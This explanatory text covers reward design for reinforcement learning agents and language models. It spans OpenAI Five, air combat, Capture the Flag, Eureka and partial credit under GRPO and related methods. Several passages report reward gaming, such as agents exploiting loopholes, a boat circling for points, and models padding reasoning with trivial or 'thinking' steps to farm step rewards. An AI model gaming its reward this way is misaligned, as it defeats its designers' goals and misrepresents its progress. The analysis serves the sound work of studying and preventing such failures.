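When a game is too complicated for such calculations, designers usually pick some rewards, train an agent, watch what it does and revise the rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year and found that 22 had used trial and error. Seven had changed the rewards to close a loophole that an agent had exploited. Thirteen had changed them because the agent stopped improving too early.

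### The reward table of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps. In April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list all its rewards, including these:

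| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Last hit (the blow that kills a unit) | −0.16 | One hero |
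| Dying | −1 | One hero |

Kills and last hits carry penalties, but both also bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. For a last hit, those rewards total roughly 0.56, and the penalty lowers this to about 0.4. A designer setting the size of one reward has to account for every other reward that the same event triggers.

A team earns more reward for destroying a barracks than for winning, but it can destroy each building only once, and doing so helps it win. Two-thirds of the reward for a building comes gradually as it loses health, and the last third comes when it is destroyed. For a tower worth 2.25, the team gets 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for the destruction.

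Last hits are easier to farm, because the game keeps sending out new computer-controlled soldiers. Two adjustments to the rewards discourage this. The program subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's, so two teams that farm equally well both earn nothing. It also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect more rewards later. Without this scaling, the agent would learn mainly from the final stages.

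Suppose each hero could either win at once or score a last hit every 10 seconds for as long as it liked, while the other team earned nothing. OpenAI (2018) described a discount factor that halves the value of a reward for every five minutes of delay. With that discount and no scaling, the last hits would be worth about 17.5 in total, compared with 5 for winning. With the scaling, they would be worth about 13 at the start of the game and 1.7 after 40 minutes, falling below the value of winning after about 18 minutes.

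Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but point out that its guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply. The reward for health is close to potential-based, since a hero loses reward when it is injured and regains it by healing. A hero loses 0.56 in reward over the first half of its health and 1.44 over the second half. But a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

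The OpenAI Five team chose the rewards once, at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game. It made small changes when new versions of Dota 2 came out and found that the original choices worked fairly well. The published experiments don't compare different reward sizes, so others might have worked better. The main training run lasted ten months, which left little opportunity to search for them. Mistakes could also go unnoticed. An early version beat good amateur players despite a bug that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

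### Training on wins alone

OpenAI tested training without intermediate rewards in the simpler game of one hero against another. An agent whose only rewards came from winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly. It reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale of playing strength, which OpenAI considered the level of a semi-professional player. The best agent trained with intermediate rewards reached 90.

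In a small experiment with full teams, an agent trained on wins alone reached a rating of 155, compared with 100 for a hand-written program. Ratings from the two experiments are not comparable. The agent needed far more games than one with the full reward table. It played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights near the end.

The researchers had to change the discount factor for this test. The ordinary agent had a planning horizon of three minutes, and the agent trained on wins alone had one of an hour. At the longer horizon, γ is 0.99996, so a win 20,000 steps away keeps 45 per cent of its value. The comparison shows that an agent can learn from wins alone if it looks far enough ahead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediate rewards because the discount factor changed too.

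### Three rewards for air combat

A simulated air battle is closer to the gunner's game. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, trained two fighter jets to shoot down a third, which followed a fixed script. The jets chose their behaviour from a set of rules, each with a weight that determined how likely they were to use it. After each battle, the program adjusted the weights of the rules they had used.

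Toubman compared different kinds of reward instead of different sizes of reward for the same hit. The first kind gave 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The second gave at least 0.75 for a win, with up to 0.25 more for winning quickly and using few missiles. It also gave up to 0.25 for a loss if the team survived a long time and fired many missiles.

The third reward depended on each missile's chance of destroying its target, which was 1 up to 50 km and fell to zero at 80 km. In training, the target survived every hit so that the program could score later missiles too. The first missile to reach the target added its chance of a kill to the reward, and each later one added its own chance multiplied by 1 minus the total so far. If the first had a 10 per cent chance and the second an 80 per cent chance, they added 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The total, 0.82, is the chance that at least one of them would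 have destroyed the target. A team could not earn more than 1 however many missiles it fired, so it had nothing to gain by hitting the target repeatedly just to collect reward.

Toubman trained each version 150 times in each of four scenarios, for 100 or 150 battles at a time:

| Reward | Final win rate | Battles before the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 63.5% | 27.8 |
| Winning, with credit for missiles and time | 62.5% | 30.4 |
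| Each missile's chance of a kill | 71.5% | 26.9 |

The turning point measures learning speed, and lower is better. Rewarding the chance of a kill raised the final win rate by 8 percentage points but did not make learning significantly faster than rewarding wins alone. Its advantage was removing luck, because a good shot earned the same reward whether or not it would have hit.

The second reward did no better than the first, and Toubman blamed the extra credit for missiles and time. The formula for adjusting the weights suggests a more specific cause:

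change in weight = max(100 × (reward − 0.5), −25)

If the program applied the formula as printed, the second reward's partial credit for a good loss had no effect. A loss earned at most 0.25, and the formula turns every reward from 0 to 0.25 into the same change of −25. The second reward would have changed only the effect of wins, which would have raised the weights by 25 to 50 instead of always by 50.

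Toubman also describes an earlier air-combat agent by Leuenberger and Wiering that earned 5 for each bullet that hit and lost 25 if the enemy shot it down. Five hits destroyed an aircraft, so the total reward for shooting down the enemy equaled the penalty for being shot down. The agent also earned up to 0.1 per step for altitude, to discourage it from crashing. At maximum altitude, 50 steps of flying earned as much as a hit.

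### Evolving the rewards

A program can also search for the sizes. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Capture the Flag, where teams score by carrying the opposing team's flag back to their own base. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The researchers decided which events were good and which were bad, and started each agent with random reward sizes between 0.1 and 10.

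One program trained 30 agents at once. Each agent learned from its own rewards, but the program ranked agents only by their chance of winning. From time to time it compared two agents. If one was weak enough, it copied the other's policy, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. The agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

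This procedure uses wins without requiring the agent to work out which actions caused them. The program needs only about 100 games, however long each one is, to distinguish a team that wins 60 per cent of its games from one that wins half.

An agent trained in the usual way on wins alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the reward came, but discounting must have contributed. A game lasted 4,500 steps, so at γ = 0.99 a win is worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at the start. Even a minute before the end, it is worth only about 0.0001.

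Agents that learned from the game's standard points, such as 6 for capturing a flag and 1 for picking one up, improved but stayed below the level of strong human players. Agents with evolved rewards passed that level, but they also had evolved learning settings, more varied opponents and a different kind of memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

The search could change the rewards only slowly. Each agent played about 450,000 games, so each reward could change at most about 22 times on average, and it takes 13 increases of 20 per cent to make a reward ten times larger. The wide range of starting values probably mattered more than the later changes. The search also couldn't turn a reward into a penalty, so the researchers had to choose the correct signs themselves.

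With four players in each game, training all 30 agents took about 3.4 million games. That is a lot of computation, but less than training a new agent from scratch for every set of rewards would take.

### Adjusting the weights while one agent learns

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a single agent instead. The designer supplies an intermediate reward, and a second learner multiplies it by a weight that can differ between states. The agent learns from both the final reward and the weighted intermediate reward, while the second learner adjusts the weights to increase only the final reward. It does this by estimating how changing a weight would change the agent's policy, and how that would change the final reward.

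When the policy-gradient gunner has an even chance of finishing a nearly sunk ship or hitting it again, and α = 0.5, raising the reward for a hit by 0.1 lowers its chance of finishing by about 1.25 percentage points after one hit. Since a one-round delay reduces the final reward by 0.049, the expected final reward falls by about 0.0006. The second learner should therefore lower the weight for hits in this state, but it could keep a high weight for hits on a fresh ship. The method can be slow because an effect this small is hard to detect in noisy games. If the gunner never sinks a ship, the second learner has no final reward to learn from.

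In tests on pole balancing and simulated robots, the method made use of helpful intermediate rewards and learned to ignore or reverse harmful ones.

*Multi-Scale Reward Shaping via an Off-Policy Ensemble*, another 2015 paper by Harutyunyan and colleagues, avoids choosing a single size. The agent learns several sets of value estimates from the same experience, each with the potential multiplied by a different constant, and chooses actions by a vote among the sets. This takes more computation but no extra games. The method doesn't use a separate measure of performance to pick the best size, so it relies on the useful estimates outvoting the others. Because every version uses potential-based shaping, they all have the same best policy.

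### Reducing intermediate rewards to zero

A designer who doesn't know the safe size can start with a large intermediate reward and gradually reduce it to zero. Knox lists this among the methods that leave the best policy unchanged, because by the end of training the agent earns only the rewards the designer wants it to maximise.

The agent may still fail to learn that policy. Suppose the designer lowers the gunner's reward for a hit from 0.2 to 0 at a steady rate over 10,000 games. For about the first 7,550 games, the reward is above the break-even size of 0.049 and the gunner learns to farm. It then has about 2,450 games to learn to finish. It may manage this if it still tries finishing now and then, but it may not if it has become almost certain to take another hit. Starting below 0.049 would avoid the problem, but a designer who knew that limit would not need to remove the reward.

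With this method, the designer has to choose how fast to lower the reward. The PIES experiments showed that this choice can depend a lot on whether the advice is good.

OpenAI Five used a related idea to teach cooperation. Early in training, each hero kept most of the reward for its own actions, making it easier to learn which actions had earned the reward. The researchers then gradually increased the portion that heroes split with their team until they split everything equally. As a result, a hero's own reward for a last hit fell from 0.4 to 0.08, while the reward for winning stayed at 5.

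### Reward functions written by language models

Evolution and learned weights can only resize rewards that a designer has already thought of. Eureka, a method that Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, has the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward function as a short program. GPT-4 reads the code of a simulated task and writes 16 candidates. A separate learning program then trains an agent with each candidate and scores the agent on the task itself, for example by how far a robot runs.

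The language model receives the best candidate and a record of how each part of its reward changed during training. It has instructions to rescale any part that is much larger than the others and to change or drop any part that hardly varies. It then writes 16 new versions. Five rounds take 80 training runs, which is practical only because the simulations are fast.

Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. As in Capture the Flag, rewards are selected using a separate score. The language model can propose a sensible-looking reward that encourages farming, but Eureka won't select it if the agent does badly at the task.

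*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* has a model suggest a potential instead of an ordinary reward, so a poor suggestion can't change the best policy.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a reward function found by trial and error may work well with one algorithm but fail with another. They call such a function overfit, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but not new data.

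They tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked them by how long the agents went without hunger during training. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They also compared four algorithms on 107 functions that human experts had written. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of settings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated:

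| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another in the first setting, it has only about a 53.5 per cent chance of beating it in the second. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since each score is an average of only ten runs. But many of the largest differences remained when the functions were run again. One function averaged about 13,000 at γ = 0.99 and 94,000 at γ = 0.8, over 1,000 new runs at each value.

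### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the same task. Participants could choose the rewards, the algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents would get a 10 dollar bonus. Participants tried about four reward functions on average.

Of the participants, 53 per cent submitted rewards for which the policy that earned the most reward was the wrong one in at least some versions of the grid. One participant's rewards were −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of these problems, and 1 for having neither. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, three steps apart, the policy that earned the most under these rewards was to eat. When they were in opposite corners, nine steps apart, it was to stay by the water and go hungry.

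The reason is the same as for the gunner that never sinks the ship. If the agent travels between opposite corners and reaches the food before becoming thirsty, it earns 0.5 per step for nine steps, then about 10 in total for eating until it becomes thirsty, then −0.05 per step on the way back. That averages 0.50 per step, but on about six trips in ten the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food and earns less. Staying by the water earns nearly 0.5 per step without that risk. Between neighbouring corners, a trip on which the agent reaches the food in time averages 0.71 per step.

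Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards by asking how good each situation was. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would add up over time. Nearly all participants added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true goal alone.

The researchers also retrained agents with every reward function each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They looked at 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final choice was valid in at least the easiest grids. For 15 of them, an abandoned function clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm.

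One of these participants had tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, which scored 138,092 with Double DQN, but submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which scored 1,031. Dividing the second set by 100 gives −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, which is fairly similar to the first set. Much of the drop in score may have come from the reward scale, and a method such as Pop-Art might have prevented it. The test also didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it doesn't show that their rewards were bad choices for the agents they submitted.

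### What selection by the true outcome can fix

A search that scores agents on the true outcome can detect rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour. It would reject the agent that stays by the water, as long as the tests included grids with food and water in opposite corners. If the tests had used only neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the experts' reward functions would have passed, compared with 47 per cent in opposite corners. The search also has to use the right outcome. If it had used the game score to evaluate OpenAI's racing boat, it would have favoured circling in the lagoon.

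Such a search doesn't prevent overfitting. Booth and colleagues ranked reward functions by the true outcome, and the rankings still changed with the discount factor, learning rate and algorithm. This may not matter to a designer who needs one trained agent, because the rewards only have to suit that agent. Booth and colleagues recommend searching for the rewards and the learning settings together, as the Capture the Flag experiment did. If the designer later changes the algorithm or discount factor, the search may have to start again.

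Overfitting matters more when researchers compare algorithms. If they tuned the rewards for one algorithm, another may do worse only because the rewards don't suit it. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest specifying rewards twice, once to define the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn it. Knox gives similar advice and adds that the two sets of rewards can have different discount factors. Knox could fully examine eight papers on self-driving cars that used intermediate rewards, and none clearly separated the two sets.

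Searching also tends to select lucky results. Suppose a designer tests 20 sizes of h for 100 games each, and the gunner's true win rate is 50 per cent with every one. With the best-scoring size, the gunner will appear to win about 59 per cent of its games. Something similar happened in the comparison of algorithms. Booth and colleagues picked out a reward function that had scored 232,055 with Double DQN over ten runs, but it averaged about 139,000 over 30 new ones. A designer should retrain with the chosen rewards from new random starts before relying on their original score.

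## Partial credit in the training of language models

Designers who train language models with rewards also have to decide how much to reward partial success. They often use tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths question with a known answer or a coding problem with a set of tests. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 learned from such rewards to check and correct its own reasoning without being told to.

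On hard questions, a model may hardly ever give a fully correct answer, which earns W = 1. Many designers therefore add rewards for using the required format, passing some of the tests, calling a tool correctly or writing a sound step of reasoning. These correspond to the gunner's hits and earn h. But the usual training method rescales the rewards for each question separately, which can cancel the designer's choice of h.

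### How GRPO compares answers

The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The advantage replaces G − b in the policy-gradient update, so the model becomes more likely to repeat answers with a positive advantage. If the model writes five answers and three are right, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22.

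If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts and writes answers in groups of 16 gets no right answer in 85 per cent of the groups. Partial credit can give the wrong answers in those groups different rewards, so that the model can still learn from them.

Take a group of four answers in which none is right and one is a partial success. The rewards are (0, 0, 0, h), with a mean of 0.25h and a standard deviation of 0.433h:

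each failure: (0 − 0.25h) / 0.433h = −0.58

the partial success: (h − 0.25h) / 0.433h = 1.73

The h cancels, so rewards of 0.01 and 0.5 have exactly the same effect. A fully correct answer among three failures would also get 1.73. (Programs usually add a tiny constant, such as a millionth, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The size of h would matter only if it were about that small.)

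The size matters again once a group contains a right answer. With rewards of (0, h, h, 1), the advantages are:

| h | Failure | Each partial success | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.91 | −0.39 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | −1.69 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

GRPO encourages the partial successes only if h is above 0.5. In general, it encourages them when

h > right answers / (right answers + failures)

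where both counts are for the same group. At h = 0.5, the model is therefore pushed towards partial successes for as long as failures outnumber right answers. As it improves, the same h begins to discourage them, so GRPO can phase out partial credit without any action by the designer. This works only if right answers keep appearing. In a group where every answer is a partial success, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing.

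The table also shows that raising h lowers the advantage of a right answer. *TIAR* (2026) reports this effect in a model trained to abstain from questions it could not answer. A higher reward for abstaining on hard questions reduced the advantage of right answers, and accuracy ended 0.76 per cent lower than with a fixed reward.

### When only partial rewards differ

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested whether a very small partial reward can dominate training. A language model carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and received a reward of 10 for completing a task. At each step it also predicted its next observation and received a small constant, λ, times the change in its prediction score since the previous step.

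These changes cancel over a whole task, as in potential-based shaping, so the prediction rewards could not add up to more than λ. Wang tried values of λ of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, at most a hundredth of the reward for completing the task. The guarantee of potential-based shaping did not apply, because the score depended on the model's own predictions, but the total looked too small to do much harm.

In all three runs, the model learned to predict almost perfectly but ended up completing no more than 1 per cent of its tasks. Early in training, many groups contained only failures, so most of the differences in reward between answers came from the prediction rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified them. The software compared up to 200 individual steps at once, which allowed advantages of 7 to 9, far above the maximum of 1.73 with four answers. When Wang removed only this division,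 the model did about as well as one with no prediction reward.

This is a preprint by a single researcher, but Wang published several predictions before the runs finished, and eleven runs with different models and settings collapsed. One complication is that the model also lost 0.1 for each invalid action, and GRPO magnified that penalty too. But models that had the penalty without the prediction reward did not collapse.

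*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a milder example, in which models were trained to recommend items and the reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. If 40 people had responded and only one recommendation in a group matched any of their answers, an item named by one person could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40, a fortyfold magnification. One model's training became unstable under this reward. Another model trained normally once the designers also controlled the length of its recommendations, so the paper treats the fortyfold figure as a worst case.

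### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives some questions more weight than others. The standard deviation is 0.5 if four of eight answers are right and 0.33 if seven are, so the division magnifies differences in the second group 1.5 times as much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, objects that the division puts the most emphasis on questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

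The revised method, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. The rewards (0, 0, 0, h) then give advantages of −0.25h and 0.75h, so a partial reward of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a right answer. RLOO, another common method, compares each answer with the average of the others. Murphy shows that RLOO's advantages are the same as Dr. GRPO's apart from a constant factor. Neither method changes the threshold of 0.5 for the group (0, h, h, 1), because the threshold depends only on the mean.

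The division can also cancel the size of a penalty. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −4.5 for a wrong answer. It should answer only when its chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5, or 0.818. But if it abstains in three of four attempts, GRPO gives the one answer an advantage of 1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) found that the threshold shifts in this way from the intended 0.818 to one half, and recommends removing the division.

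Removing the division does not always improve results. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, a number puzzle. In the recommendation experiments, however, dividing within each group helped a model with 2 billion parameters.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that extra weight on rarely solved questions can be useful. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a right answer, while Dr. GRPO maximises p itself. Under GRPO, a small increase in p therefore counts 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5.

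### Rewarding some of the tests

In coding tasks, an obvious partial reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared it with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. They trained three models for 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 answers per problem, and then tested them on 403 new problems:

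| Model and method | Solved in one attempt: all or nothing | Solved in one attempt: share of tests | Solved within 16 attempts: all or nothing | Solved within 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
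| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit gave no reliable advantage. In every comparison, models trained with it solved slightly fewer problems within 16 attempts, by seven to nine out of 403. It sped up early training for the DeepSeek model with GRPO, but the lead later disappeared. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, perhaps because RLOO does not magnify partial rewards when right answers are scarce.

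Li and colleagues also gave partial credit for only the first 256 updates. The DeepSeek model then solved 40.6 per cent of the problems in one attempt and 57.8 per cent within 16 attempts, almost the same as with all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

To find out why partial credit did not help, the researchers took 392 problems for which the model had written no correct program and tested whether one update based on partial credit made a known correct program more likely. The update made almost no difference. Another language model sorted the wrong programs into those that needed only a small repair and those whose approach could never work. In 116 of the 318 groups of programs that contained both kinds, the best program with an unworkable approach passed more tests than the best program that needed only a small repair.

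A program that passes more tests is not always closer to being correct. In one problem, a program had to fill each cell of a grid with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the cells together and then divided by each cell in turn. The numbers became so large that the program ran out of time, but it had already passed 84 per cent of the tests. Another attempt used a better method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so training with partial credit pushed the model away from the better method.

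### When partial success crowds out full success

Partial credit can slow a model down even when the partial success is a real step towards the goal. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simple policy-gradient learner with a separate preference for each answer. On average, the preference for an answer grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

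Suppose a model gives a right answer 1 per cent of the time, a partly right one 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise, with h = 0.5. The average reward is 0.41. The preference for the partly right answer grows at 0.80 × 0.09 = 0.072, and the preference for the right answer at 0.01 × 0.59 = 0.006. The right answer has a much larger advantage, but the model gives it so rarely that its probability falls. With h = 0, its probability would rise.

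Shang and colleagues proved that this can delay learning for any length of time if the right answer is rare enough at the start. The delay resembles lock-in but doesn't depend on bad luck, because the calculation uses exact averages.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the untrained model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

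The model may get stuck because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Once all the answers in a group follow only the easier instruction, they earn equal rewards, which provide no signal for learning to follow the harder one.

In some cases, however, one instruction was much easier than the other, yet the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward also works only if the model succeeds fully at least occasionally. A sensible first step is therefore to measure how often the untrained model succeeds fully and how often partly.

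*Beyond Binary* (2026) gives each test its own weight to make partial credit more informative. The plain share of tests passed can be misleading, because if nine tests out of ten cover simple cases, a program that handles only those earns 0.9. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight and found no improvement, but their weights differed from those in *Beyond Binary*.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives programs partial credit even if they pass no tests. A program earns a total of 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. This suits a model whose programs often crash or print nothing. But if one program in a group of four has invalid syntax, two print nonsense and one is right, the rewards are (0, 0.6, 0.6, 1). The nonsense programs score above the group's average of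 0.55, so GRPO would encourage them.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

A designer can also train a second model to score each step of a solution and add up the scores. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a language model could get a very high return this way by repeating unnecessary steps, which is a form of farming. If a sound but trivial step scores 0.9, ten extra steps like it add 9 to the return, while a correct answer adds only 1.

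The paper proposes two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 receives 0 and one that scores 0.3 receives −0.5, so padding a solution with trivial steps adds no reward. Delta replaces the scores with the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores then cancel in the sum, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total can't keep growing as the solution gets longer. The two remedies can be used together.

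*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. Its remedy is to define the return from any step as the lowest score from there to the end, instead of the sum:

| Scores of the steps | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus ten trivial steps at 0.9 | 11.8 | 0.2 |

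When the return is the lowest score, extra steps can't make up for a bad one. This also helps locate the mistake. The return is 0.2 from each of the first three steps but 0.8 from the fourth, so a sound step after the error isn't penalized. In a training example from the paper, this method lowered the probability of the first incorrect step the most.

A solution of only trivial steps would still have a lowest step score of 0.9. The designer therefore also needs to reward the right answer, by enough to make the harder steps worth attempting.

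### Weights for format, tools and correctness

Many models earn several rewards for the same answer. Adding these rewards together before GRPO normalises the total loses some of the information in them. Suppose a model writes two answers and the first earns nothing. The second might earn 1 for its format, or 2 if it is also correct. The advantages are −1 and 1 in either case.

*GDPO* (2026) avoids this by normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. The advantages are now −1 and 1 if the second answer earns only the format reward, and −2 and 2 if it earns both. GDPO then rescales the advantages across all the questions in the batch so that the updates don't grow as the number of rewards increases. On a tool-calling task, GDPO improved both format and correctness more than GRPO did.

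When each reward is normalised separately, its original size has no effect in any group, including those with right answers. If the designer halves the format reward, its standard deviation also halves and the advantages stay the same. A designer who wants format to count for less has to apply a smaller weight to the format reward after normalising it.

Ordinary GRPO cancels some bonuses too. If every right answer in a group earns an extra 0.3, the rewards change from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1.3, 1.3), but the advantages stay the same. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves a general version of this result. A bonus for correct format also has no effect in groups where every answer earns it.

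*ToolRL* (2025) studied reward sizes for models that use tools such as search engines. Splitting the reward into detailed parts made learning steadier and more effective. *ToolSample* (2025), which uses the same kind of reward, lists the parts as the format, the tool name, the parameter names and the parameter values. *ToolRL* also found that changing the reward scale during training helped models progress from simple to complex behaviour. With GRPO, such changes have an effect only if they alter the relative sizes of the parts. Rewards for longer reasoning could make the model worse.

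Designers have no standard approach to partial credit. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts *ToolRL* with Tool-N1, which uses an all-or-nothing reward, and Tool-Zero, which changes how strictly it scores the parts as training proceeds.

*ToolVision* (2026) gives a full set of weights for a model that answers questions about images:

reward = correct answer + 0.2 × correct format + w × successful tool use − 0.05 × (tool calls beyond six)

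The weight w is 0.5 for questions where tools clearly help, 0.2 where they help a little, and 0 for the rest. A right answer in the correct format, with successful use of a helpful tool, earns 1.7, while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.2.

The reward for tool use requires a right answer and no failed calls, so the model can't get it by calling tools pointlessly. It can still get the format reward for a wrong answer. If GRPO were used on a group of four wrong answers and only one had the correct format, that answer would get an advantage of 1.73, the maximum for a group that size, even though the format reward has a weight of only 0.2.

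These methods give every word of an answer the same advantage, so training can make a correct tool name less likely because a parameter was wrong. *AnchorCredit* (2026) instead applies each part of the reward to the part of the answer it was given for.

### Random rewards

An experiment from 2025 raised the question of how much these rewards teach a model at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for right answers with increasingly uninformative ones. The untrained model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. After 300 updates, its score had risen by:

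| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards decided by a coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, but Shao and colleagues think they strengthened the model's useful tendency to write Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9 per cent of problems when it wrote code and 28.0 per cent when it did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as high as 95.6 per cent.

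If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that change would explain about 10 of the 21.4 points. In a simpler test that also supports the idea, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, and its score rose to 64.4 per cent. Llama and OLMo2 models, which did not have a useful coding habit, mostly gained little from the coin toss or got worse.

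How random rewards strengthen a habit is less clear. The 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues suggests that the cause is GRPO's limit on how far one update can change each word's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This favours what the model already tends to write. Without the limit, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

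Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this effect is too weak to teach the model anything useful. They argue that the limit makes the model more certain of its answers, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, so the gains may not depend on behavior specific to Qwen.

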